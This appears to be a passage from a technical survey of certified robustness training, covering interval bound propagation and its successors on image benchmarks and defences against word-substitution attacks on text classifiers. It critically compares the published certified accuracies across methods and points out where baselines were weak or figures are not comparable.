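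hBox has jumps of a different kind. Consider ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0. While the neurons are undecided, hBox forgets that the two terms are equal and gives a lower bound of −1 − w. This gets worse as w approaches 1, where it nears −2. At w = 1 both neurons become active, hBox tracks them exactly, and the bound jumps to 0. A gradient step that tries to raise the bound therefore moves w away from the point where the bound would become exact.

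The other property is sensitivity, which is how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Suppose we shift all first-layer weights by t times a fixed direction. IBP only adds up limits and applies ReLUs, so its bounds remain piecewise linear in t. Linear methods also use the slope of the chord, u/(u − l), where u and l both depend on t. Later layers add up these fractions and use the sums in new fractions. In a network with three affine layers of 100 neurons, a CROWN or DeepZ bound is, in the worst case, a ratio of polynomials of degree 60,000. Ratios of such high degree can have many local optima in which training gets stuck.

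The table alone is weak support for this explanation, because only IBP has both good properties, and anything else peculiar to IBP would explain the ranking equally well. An experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before a ReLU by a fixed amount on each side. They also built versions whose widening jumps between zero and that amount as the interval's limits change, which makes them tighter than the fixed version but discontinuous. With a widening of 1, the fixed version reached 80.0% on MNIST. A version with few jumps reached 81.8%, so the extra tightness helped. With a thousand times as many jumps, the result fell to 57.0% and varied widely between runs.

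Jumps alone can therefore ruin training. Removing them from existing methods was harder, because each fix made some other property worse, and none of the modified methods outperformed IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, changed the training procedure but kept the same bounds. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to those weights, drawn from a normal distribution. In the one-neuron example, averaging turns the drop at w = 0 into a slope, because the average near 0 includes values from both sides. They proved that the averaged loss is continuous and has derivatives of every order, provided that the original loss doesn't grow too fast.

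On one small network, random changes with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ left a bad local minimum in place, those with 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and those with 5 × 10⁻⁴ flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it. Their more thorough method evaluates the loss of 256 altered copies of the network and uses no gradients. The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network trained with ordinary gradients or with this method. The linear bounds are DeepPoly's, which are the same as CROWN's.

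| Data and ε | IBP, ordinary | IBP, smoothed | Linear, ordinary | Linear, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 87.0 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 21.8 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

When both methods use smoothing, linear bounds outperform IBP in every row, so the paradox disappears. But smoothing makes IBP worse, presumably because 256 copies give only a rough estimate of the best direction in which to adjust many thousands of weights. A fairer comparison for smoothed linear training is IBP with ordinary gradients. Linear bounds then score 0.3 and 1.3 points higher at the smaller ε and about 3 points lower at the larger.

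A faster variant averages ordinary gradients at two altered copies, which only doubles the computation. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised certified accuracy with linear bounds from 53.2% to 54.9%, while IBP reached 45.4%. Linear bounds were therefore almost eight points ahead of IBP even without smoothing, which contradicts the paradox as usually stated. Part of the difference may arise because Balauca and colleagues certified every network with the same strong verifier, while Jovanović and colleagues used the training bounds. But with the same verifier, IBP was one point ahead on the smaller network in the table, so the architecture matters too.

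Computation remains an obstacle. Balauca and colleagues couldn't run fully linear training on the seven-layer network that the best image results use.

### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

CROWN-IBP can avoid part of the difficulty by changing its bounds during training. In the mixed version, which Xu and colleagues also used on text, the weight β of the linear bound falls from 1 to 0 while the input box grows to full size. Early on, the network's random initial weights make IBP's intervals extremely wide, so the linear bound gives a more useful training signal. By the time the box is large, the network has adapted and training can switch to IBP. Jovanović and colleagues report that the mixed version often outperforms pure IBP, but their table shows the version that keeps β at 1 throughout.

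The linear part is expensive when there are many classes. The backward calculation bounds the correct class's lead over each other class, so its cost grows with the number of classes. Xu and colleagues removed this factor with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the network's only output. The cross-entropy loss for correct class y is

log(1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − z_y)), with the sum over all other classes i.

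Loss fusion treats the exponentials in the loss and their sum as extra layers, so one backward calculation bounds the loss directly. Each epoch then needs one such calculation per image in addition to IBP, whether there are ten classes or the 200 of Tiny ImageNet. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative requires bounding only one difference between class scores, so loss fusion doesn't reduce the number of calculations there.

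On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Xu and colleagues reported verified errors of 69.56% for IBP and 66.62% for the mixed method with loss fusion, which correspond to certified accuracies of 30.44% and 33.38%. In 2021, Shi and colleagues raised plain IBP's certified accuracy to 34.97% with better starting weights and a penalty on exploding intervals. Much of the apparent benefit of linear bounds had come from comparing them with an IBP recipe that could still be improved.

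### Propagating smaller boxes

SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses IBP on a smaller box. According to *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), it first runs a gradient attack to find a point in the original box where the loss is high. It then places a much smaller box around that point, inside the original one, and propagates only the small box. The loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, because an error may lie outside the small box. The certificates remain valid because a verifier checks the whole original box after training.

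SABR's box stays small and surrounds a suspected error, unlike the box that Jia and colleagues used on text, which surrounds the original word and grows to full size during training.

MTL-IBP reaches a similar compromise by mixing losses:

γ · (IBP loss) + (1 − γ) · (loss at the attack's point).

The IBP loss overestimates the true worst-case loss and the attack loss underestimates it, so mixing them with a weight γ between 0 and 1 can give a closer estimate. TAPS instead splits the network, propagating intervals through the first part and running an attack on the second.

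In Mao and colleagues' experiments, the tightness τ of a SABR-trained network depended mainly on the size of the small box and hardly on ε. Shrinking the box lowered τ and raised both clean and certified accuracy, until the box was 0.4 times the original radius and τ was about 0.5. This fits their explanation that full IBP training constrains the weights more than robustness requires.

These networks need more work to certify. For an MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of the test images. Reaching 63.2% required a complete verifier, which splits undecided neurons into cases until it finds a proof or an error. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, spent 1,585 hours verifying their SABR networks for this setting, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 227 hours and gave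 the same ranking. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark called "Challenging Certified Training".

### The current standing

Comparisons between these methods have been unreliable because researchers tuned new methods carefully but copied the results for older ones from earlier papers. *CTBENCH* retrained them all in one program with the same architecture and verifier. Kaulen and colleagues went further and searched automatically over all of each method's settings, with 300 training runs per method and task. They looked for the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, since comparing methods at a single trade-off can favour whichever one suits it.

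The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The 2024 columns come from *CTBENCH*. The 2026 columns show the configurations that Kaulen and colleagues selected to compare with *CTBENCH*. Ordinary training of the same architecture reaches a clean accuracy of 91.3%.

| Method | 2/255 (2024) | 2/255 (2026) | 8/255 (2024) | 8/255 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 – 56.0 | 69.2 – 56.0 | 48.5 – 35.3 | 51.0 – 35.4 |
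| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 – 57.1 | 76.3 – 60.9 | 48.3 – 32.6 | 52.5 – 34.4 |
| SABR | 77.9 – 63.6 | 80.2 – 64.4 | 52.7 – 35.3 | 56.1 – 34.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 – 64.4 | 79.9 – 64.5 | 54.3 – 35.4 | 54.2 – 35.3 |

At 8/255, after eight years of work, newer methods certify little more than well-tuned IBP, although they keep more clean accuracy. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than IBP. The gap is larger on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, where MTL-IBP certified 30.7% and IBP certified 21.6% in the 2026 search.

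CROWN-IBP improved most from better tuning. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is now five points higher than IBP's and its clean accuracy seven points higher. Certified accuracy at 2/255 benefited from keeping a larger share of the linear bound until the end of training, while at 8/255 that share had to fall to almost zero. This agrees with the smoothing experiments, where linear bounds also did best at small ε. The paradox therefore seems to arise mainly with large perturbations and the usual ways of training.

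All the figures in the table are somewhat too high as estimates for new images, because Kaulen and colleagues, like most earlier researchers, chose the settings on the test set. They did this to keep their results comparable. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with separate validation images, the trade-offs were almost always worse. They also treat differences of up to half a point as noise. Readers can download 145 of the networks from *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* and check them.

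### What intervals can certify in principle

Despite the loss of accuracy, networks with tight intervals can represent good classifiers, as Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error margin above zero, there is a ReLU network whose IBP interval on every box in the region matches the function's true range to within that margin at both ends. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network and doesn't show that training would find it.

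In 2021 the same three researchers proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness specification for those points that interval analysis can't prove. A stronger result holds for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius, even though the points are spaced 2 apart and their neighbourhoods don't overlap.

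The general results don't contradict each other, because the positive theorem lets us choose a network to suit a given function and margin, while the limit for three points applies when the network is fixed first and the specification is chosen against it.

Mao and colleagues summarise the obstacle as points where a function isn't invertible. The absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), illustrates the difficulty. On [0, r], IBP finds the exact range, [0, r]. On [−r, r], the true range is still [0, r], but each ReLU can reach r, so IBP returns [0, 2r]. As r shrinks, the excess eventually falls below any fixed margin, consistent with the positive theorem, but the interval remains twice as wide as the true range.

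Mao and colleagues cite a proof by Wang and colleagues that IBP training reaches a global optimum with high probability if the network is wide enough. A global optimum of the IBP loss can still have poor clean accuracy, so the proof doesn't remove the trade-off.

### From pixels to words

None of these training studies includes text. Kaulen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other data or to attacks other than bounded changes to each pixel. For word substitution, the only direct comparison of loose and tight training bounds seems to be Xu and colleagues' experiment on one-layer models, where most differences were within the variation between runs. No one appears to have published a measurement of τ on a text classifier or a test of Gaussian smoothing or SABR against substitution sets.

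The image results may not transfer to text because a text model has another way to tighten its bounds. On images, ε fixes the input box, but a text model can shrink the box by moving synonyms closer together, as Jia and colleagues' CNN did. This narrows both the true range and the IBP interval, so τ wouldn't necessarily reflect it. It may also reduce accuracy less than restricting the weights of later layers does, since the model should treat true synonyms alike anyway.

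SABR would need some adaptation for text, because a gradient attack on the box around a word's substitutes usually ends at a point that corresponds to no word, and training would then defend against an input that can't occur. Placing the small box around the most harmful combination of real substitutes would avoid this, but would require a discrete search in every training step. Certification could be a bigger problem, because a text classifier trained like the best image models might need minutes to certify each film review, while IBP takes almost no time.

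## Later defences measured against IBP on word substitutions

Most attempts to beat the 2019 results kept the interval rules and changed something else, such as the word vectors or the training penalty. Others replaced the single classifier with a vote over many random variations of the input. Several of these methods have large reported gains over IBP on IMDB. Some of the gains are real, but part of the improvement comes from comparison with a poorly tuned version of IBP, and two papers use "certified" to describe accuracy under attack.

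### Pulling synonyms together

Wang and colleagues try to shrink the box at the input with a loss called EIBC (embedding interval bound constraint), which moves each word's vector separately. Jia and colleagues had already let training reshape the boxes, but their linear layer transforms every word's vector in the same way.

For a word w with vector φ(w), EIBC finds the largest distance to any substitute w′ in each coordinate j and adds up these distances:

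D(w) = Σⱼ max |φ(w)ⱼ − φ(w′)ⱼ|.

If D(w) is 0, the word and all its substitutes have the same vector and the box is a single point. Minimising D alone would merge whole chains of near-synonyms, including "good" and "bad". EIBC therefore also draws M random words v₁, …, v_M from the vocabulary and rewards distance from them, up to a cap α:

loss(w) = D(w) − (1/M) Σ min(‖φ(w) − φ(vₖ)‖, α) + α.

Here ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences over all coordinates. A random word at least α away has no further effect. Wang and colleagues use α = 10. In their tests, a small α left all words close together and lowered clean accuracy, while a large α widened the boxes and lowered certified accuracy.

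They also prove that narrow boxes help. An affine layer with weights W turns input deviations r into output deviations of at most |W|r, and an activation function multiplies a deviation by at most its steepest slope. Applying these bounds layer by layer shows that no logit can move more than K · d from its value on the original text. K depends only on the network's weights, and d is the largest coordinate distance between any word of the text and one of its substitutes. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 2Kd, the prediction is certified.

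The proof assumes fixed weights, but training changes them. If we halve every word vector and double the weights of the first layer, d halves and K doubles, but every prediction and output interval stays the same. So the theorem alone can't show that EIBC raises certified accuracy. That depends on whether the network can still separate the classes with the new vectors without larger weights.

The experiments suggest that it can. Wang and colleagues tested the CNN from Jia and colleagues and a slightly larger one, TextCNN, whose filters span two, three or four words. The next table shows the median certified accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

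| Training | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, TextCNN | Yelp, TextCNN | SST, TextCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.00 | 76.73 | 88.72 | 69.15 |
| EIBC, then normal | 72.22 | 72.37 | 89.51 | 66.86 |
| EIBC with IBP | 84.40 | 84.78 | 93.66 | 76.95 |

The classifier in the middle row trains for one epoch on the finished word vectors, with no bounds in its loss, and comes within about four points of IBP on IMDB. Further normal training lowered certified accuracy, probably because nothing keeps K small. Combining EIBC with IBP training gives the best result in every column and takes half as many epochs as IBP alone.

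Wang and colleagues show clean accuracy only for EIBC with normal training, and only in a graph. But certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the TextCNN trained with both methods must have a clean accuracy of at least 84.78% on IMDB. Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN reached a clean accuracy of 81%, so the higher certified accuracy doesn't seem to come with lower clean accuracy.

Part of EIBC's gain over IBP alone depends on words that an attacker can't change. Jia and colleagues deleted every word without a counter-fitted vector. Wang and colleagues kept such words if they had a GloVe vector, because deleting them would have left some short Yelp reviews empty. When Wang and colleagues deleted these words from IMDB reviews, IBP's certified accuracy fell from 76.73% to 76.16%, and that of EIBC with IBP fell from 84.78% to 82.40%. This reduced the gain from 8.1 points to 6.2.

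Certified accuracy on IMDB also depended on the choice of distance. It was 81.47% with Euclidean distance, but only 60.60% with the largest difference in any single coordinate, far below IBP without EIBC. Wang and colleagues explain that the latter distance constrains only one coordinate at a time. The cap may also have contributed, because they report using α = 10 in all experiments, and a difference of 10 is enormous in one coordinate, though modest as a total over 300.

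EIBC also helps when the list of synonyms is incomplete. Wang and colleagues trained models on a random share of each word's substitutes, from 10% to 70%, and certified them against the full sets. IBP's certified accuracy dropped quickly as the share shrank, while EIBC with normal training stayed fairly stable, probably because a word's substitutes are mostly close to one another, so moving some of them closer to the word also moves the others closer.

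### A separate interval for each number of edits

Interval bounds normally can't make use of a budget, but in 2021 Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni found a way to use one for LSTMs. Their method, ARC (abstractive recursive certification), relies on a recurrent network keeping everything it has read in a single state. All altered sentences that begin with the same ten words reach the same state after those words, so ARC needs to process that beginning only once.

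ARC groups the altered beginnings of a sentence by the number of edits they contain and stores an interval for the states in each group. Let H(i, j) be an interval that contains every state the network can reach after i words with exactly j substitutions. Word i is either the original or a substitute, so H(i, j) must contain

- the states reached from H(i−1, j) by reading the original word, and
- the states reached from H(i−1, j−1) by reading any of its substitutes.

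This has the same structure as the dynamic programme that Xu and colleagues use to evaluate linear bounds under a budget, but ARC applies it to the network's states.

For example, suppose a recurrent network adds up one number per word. A sentence has three words, each with the value 0, and each word has a substitute with the value 1. Ordinary IBP gives [0, 3] for the final sum, whatever the budget. With ARC's grouping, the sum is exactly 0 after no substitutions and 1 after one, so for δ = 1 the result is [0, 1], which is the true range.

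The same method covers edits that change the length of the text. If an edit deletes word i, the state doesn't change at that step, so H(i, j) must also contain H(i−1, j−1). If an edit duplicates the word, the network reads it twice. The method still works when these edits shift the later words because a recurrent network has no fixed positions. Huang and colleagues' stretched simplex can't handle such edits.

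ARC still loses precision each time it encloses states from different edits in one box, because the box also contains states that no sentence produces. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, describe ARC as effective for up to two word substitutions and much weaker beyond that. In Jia and colleagues' task, every word may change, so there is no budget to track and the grouping helps little.

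### Bounding how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud's own method bounds the network's sensitivity to its input. Let F be a function with inputs xⱼ and outputs Fᵢ. A growth bound matrix M for F satisfies

|∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every x in the permitted region.

If we move in a straight line from the original input x to an altered input x + δ, no output can change faster than these limits allow. Therefore

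|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|.

The limits in M must hold along the whole line. They do if the region is a box around all the substitutes, because a box contains the straight line between any two of its points. If F is the whole classifier and these limits keep the correct class ahead, the result is a certificate. During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of M's entries to the loss as a penalty.

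The published LSTM version of Bouri and Saoud's bound does not cover every allowed text, so it is not a certificate for word substitutions. In this version, F is a single cell, which takes in one word and the state left by the previous words, and M is computed only for the last cell in each reading direction. A change to an earlier word reaches this cell through the state, so the bound would need a limit on how far the state can move, which their method doesn't calculate. Because the network reads in both directions, even the last word of the text affects the backward direction's final cell through all the states in between. Extending the bound through every cell could make it a certificate, but looseness would then build up from word to word, as in IBP.

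In the CNN version, F includes the convolution over the whole text and the max pooling after it, which keeps each filter's highest value. This bound takes every word into account, but it still has to pass through the final layer, and it can be extremely loose. Suppose a filter reads three words at a time and one substitution can change its value by at most 1. Then no window's value can change by more than 3, so neither can the highest value, and IBP gives this limit. But any word might be in the window with the highest value for some input, so every word has nonzero entries in M and contributes to the sum. For a review of 200 words, the resulting limit could be as high as 200.

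Bouri and Saoud describe their bidirectional LSTM's 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", about 16.7 points above IBP's 67.6%. But both figures are accuracies under an attack called particle swarm optimisation (PSO), and Bouri and Saoud don't report any certified accuracy. PSO takes its substitutes from HowNet, a lexical database, rather than from Jia and colleagues' sets, so 84.3% isn't even an upper bound on robust accuracy for those sets.

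The method looks more useful as a training penalty. The next table shows the percentage accuracy on IMDB, both clean and under three attacks. PWWS replaces words one at a time with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary, and the genetic attack is from Alzantot and colleagues.

| Model | Training | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | IBP | 81.7 | 75.9 | 76.0 | 75.9 |
| CNN | growth bound | 90.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 84.3 |
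| LSTM | IBP | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| LSTM | growth bound | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |

On the CNN, the penalty does about as well as IBP against two of the attacks and keeps 8.5 points more clean accuracy. On the LSTM, it does better than IBP in every column, and an epoch takes 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. The PSO results are harder to interpret because PSO is about as strong as the other attacks against IBP and the other earlier defences that Bouri and Saoud tested, but much weaker against their own models. This could be a real effect of the penalty, or the attack may have run with different settings. IBP also guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack that stays within the certified substitution sets, while a stronger attack could lower the growth-bound accuracies by any amount.

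Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy on IMDB with BERT under the TextFooler attack, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. Their BERT is frozen and supplies word vectors to a smaller network, and the penalty applies only to that network. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for every word in the review, and nothing limits the size of the change, so the result shows robustness only to TextFooler on the 500 reviews tested.

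### Adding curvature

*S-GBT* extends the method with limits on second derivatives. A smooth growth bound tensor T satisfies |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ, and the new bound on the change in the output is

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

Adding the curvature term to the original bound can't make it tighter, because the term is never negative. The term would help if the bound used the slope at the original text instead of M, the largest slope anywhere. For example, if F(x) = x² on [−1, 1] and the input changes from 0 to 0.1, F changes by 0.01. The largest slope is 2, so the original bound is 0.2, and adding the curvature term raises it to 0.21. The slope at 0 is 0, so using that slope with the curvature term gives exactly 0.01.

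However, that improvement would not work with max pooling, because the slope jumps when a different window has the maximum value, and second derivatives don't capture that jump. The LSTM version again covers only the last cell in each direction.

The reported accuracies are even harder to compare with IBP's. *S-GBT* measures accuracy under attack only on texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, which is why its CNN has a clean accuracy of 79.4% on IMDB but 92.3% under PSO. The comparison figures for IBP and the growth bound matrix are computed over all texts. Multiplying S-GBT's two accuracies gives an approximate comparable figure, shown in the last column of the next table. All figures are accuracies under PSO in per cent. Yahoo! Answers is a dataset of questions on ten topics.

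| Data and model | IBP | Growth bound matrix | S-GBT, as published | S-GBT, out of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 75.9 | 84.3 | 92.3 | 73.3 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 67.6 | 84.3 | 92.4 | 81.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 54.8 | 67.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 47.0 | 68.6 | 89.8 | 59.6 |

S-GBT's largest published gain over the growth bound matrix is 23.4 points, for the CNN on Yahoo! Answers. When the two are compared on a common basis, this gain becomes a loss of about ten points, and S-GBT scores below the growth bound matrix in all four rows and below IBP in the first.

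### Voting over random substitutions

Randomised smoothing classifies many random variations of a text and predicts the class with the most votes. Its certificate depends only on the vote shares and on how it generates the variations, so it doesn't need to bound the network, which can be any depth.

SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applies this to synonyms. Each word has a noise set, and SAFER creates each variation by replacing every word with a random member of its noise set. Suppose an attacker replaces a word with a synonym whose noise set is the same size and shares nine out of ten members. Then 90% of the random choices for that word are equally likely before and after the attack, so the vote for a class can change by at most 10 percentage points. With k such replacements, the overlap is at least 0.9ᵏ, so the vote can change by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 19 points for two replacements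 and 41 for five. A class with 95% of the votes therefore keeps its majority after five replacements but could lose it after six.

In a long review where every word may change, the noise sets of synonyms therefore have to be almost identical, which causes the same difficulty that Jia and colleagues found with merging synonyms. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* identifies this as SAFER's main weakness. In its experiments, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as noise increased.

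### CISS: intervals first, noise afterwards

*Causal Intervention* presents CISS (causal intervention by semantic smoothing), which combines voting with IBP. The certificate doesn't depend on the theory behind the name, which is that attacks exploit features such as style that correlate with the label without causing it, and that random noise removes the influence of these features.

CISS first passes the text through a shallow convolutional encoder that turns it into a vector s. IBP gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each coordinate over all allowed substitutions, using Jia and colleagues' method. No substitution can then move the vector further than

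R̂ = √( Σ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² ).

CISS adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of s. A small decoder and BERT classify the noisy vector, and the prediction is the class that wins most often. A known theorem on smoothing states that if a class wins with probability p > ½, it keeps winning when the vector moves by less than

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.95 this distance is 1.64σ, and for p = 0.99 it is 2.33σ. If R̂ is smaller, no allowed substitution can change the prediction.

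The intervals pass only through the encoder, so BERT's depth doesn't widen them. CISS can therefore certify a classifier on which IBP alone had no usable result. Training adds a penalty whenever R̂ comes too close to the certified distance, which trains the encoder to keep its intervals narrow and BERT to give clear majorities. Reducing the penalty weight to a sixteenth of its normal value lowered certified accuracy on IMDB from 75.25% to 48.13%. Changing σ from 0.5 to 4 hardly affected certified accuracy on Yelp, presumably because the encoder can scale its vectors to match the noise.

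On IMDB, CISS certified 76.45% of reviews, compared with 69.20% for SAFER on BERT and 68.60% for Jia and colleagues' IBP-trained CNN. On Yelp, CISS certified 90.58%, SAFER 80.63% and IBP 83.81%. The CISS study also measured accuracy under an attack that searches the convex hull of the substitutes. On IMDB, CISS reached 78.29% under this attack, 1.8 points above its certified accuracy, and IBP reached 74.80%, 6.2 points above its own. SAFER's accuracies under attack equal its certified ones to two decimal places on both datasets, so they may be the certified figures repeated.

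### What a statistical guarantee costs

Nobody can calculate a vote share exactly for a network like BERT, so smoothing methods estimate it from samples. CISS draws 50 noisy vectors to choose a class and another 30,000 to find a lower limit on that class's vote share with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whereas an IBP certificate is a proof, apart from rounding errors.

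The number of samples also limits the distance that can be certified. Even if all 30,000 votes agree, the lower limit on p is about 0.9998, which gives a distance of 3.5σ. With 300 samples and 95% confidence, which the study used to test its settings, the maximum distance is 2.3σ.

Certifying one review takes 30,050 passes through BERT, so certifying all 25,000 IMDB test reviews would take about 750 million. IBP needs the equivalent of about two passes through a small network per review. The vote is also part of the prediction, so a user has to run the classifier many times even without a certificate. The guarantee doesn't apply to a single pass through BERT, which gives only one vote.

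Later smoothing methods extend the approach to other edits and larger models. RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them, and Text-CRS (2024) is a more general framework for certifying robustness to attacks on text. CluCERT (2025) applies smoothing with synonym substitutions to large language models. IBP has no comparable results for models of this size, but smoothing them requires a pass through a very large network for every vote.

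### Which comparisons are fair

The next table gives certified accuracies on IMDB, in per cent, against attackers who may change every word. All rows use Jia and colleagues' substitution sets. Rows marked "filtered" also use their language-model filter, which makes the task easier. Wang and colleagues probably didn't use a filter, since they don't mention one and their figure for Jia and colleagues' version of IBP is close to the unfiltered figure in the CISS study.

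| Method | Measured by | Architecture | Substitutes | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2019 version | Jia and colleagues | CNN | filtered | 74.2 |
| IBP, 2019 version | CISS study | CNN | all | 68.60 |
| IBP, 2019 version | Wang and colleagues | CNN | probably all | 67.83 |
| IBP, retuned | Wang and colleagues | CNN | probably all | 76.00 |
| IBP, retuned | Wang and colleagues | TextCNN | probably all | 76.73 |
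| EIBC with IBP | Wang and colleagues | CNN | probably all | 84.40 |
| EIBC with IBP | Wang and colleagues | TextCNN | probably all | 84.78 |
| SAFER | CISS study | BERT | all | 69.20 |
| CISS | CISS study | BERT | all | 76.45 |
| IBP | CISS study | BERT | all | none usable |

The growth bound methods are missing because they have no certified accuracies, and ARC because its certificates limit the number of edits.

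The fairest comparison is between retuned IBP and EIBC with IBP, because the same researchers trained both with the same CNN and vocabulary and put effort into the baseline. EIBC gained 8.4 points. However, they chose IBP's settings by certified accuracy and don't mention a separate development set, so they may have used test reviews to choose them.

Retuning alone raised IBP on that CNN from 67.83% to 76.00%, almost as large a gain as EIBC then added. Wang and colleagues raised the final worst-case weight λ from 0.8 to 1, lowered the learning rate gradually instead of stopping early, and kept more of the vocabulary. The vocabulary change probably accounts for little of the gain, since it made a difference of only 0.6 points on TextCNN. Comparisons with the original version of IBP therefore overstate the advantage of newer methods, as they do for images.

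This matters most for CISS, whose 7.9-point lead over IBP is that of a large pretrained model over a small CNN trained with the 2019 settings. Retuned IBP on TextCNN reaches 76.73%, slightly more than CISS with BERT, and IBP's certificates are proofs. On this evidence, smoothing certifies no more IMDB reviews than IBP. Smoothing may have an advantage in clean accuracy, since the CISS study's graphs show a better trade-off for CISS than for its IBP baseline, but they don't include retuned IBP.

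The comparison between CISS and SAFER is fairer because both use BERT and the same substitution sets. However, Ye, Gong and Liu designed SAFER for a simpler table of substitutes, and the figure here comes from the CISS study.

EIBC with IBP is ahead of both BERT methods, but by less than Wang and colleagues' comparison suggests. They list CISS at 75.25%, its result on only 300 samples. The main CISS result is 76.45%, which reduces EIBC's lead from 9.5 points to 8.3. The two methods could also work together, because CISS starts with an interval-bounded encoder and narrower boxes around the synonyms should reduce R̂. Wang and colleagues plan to combine EIBC with other certified defences but have not tested it with CISS.
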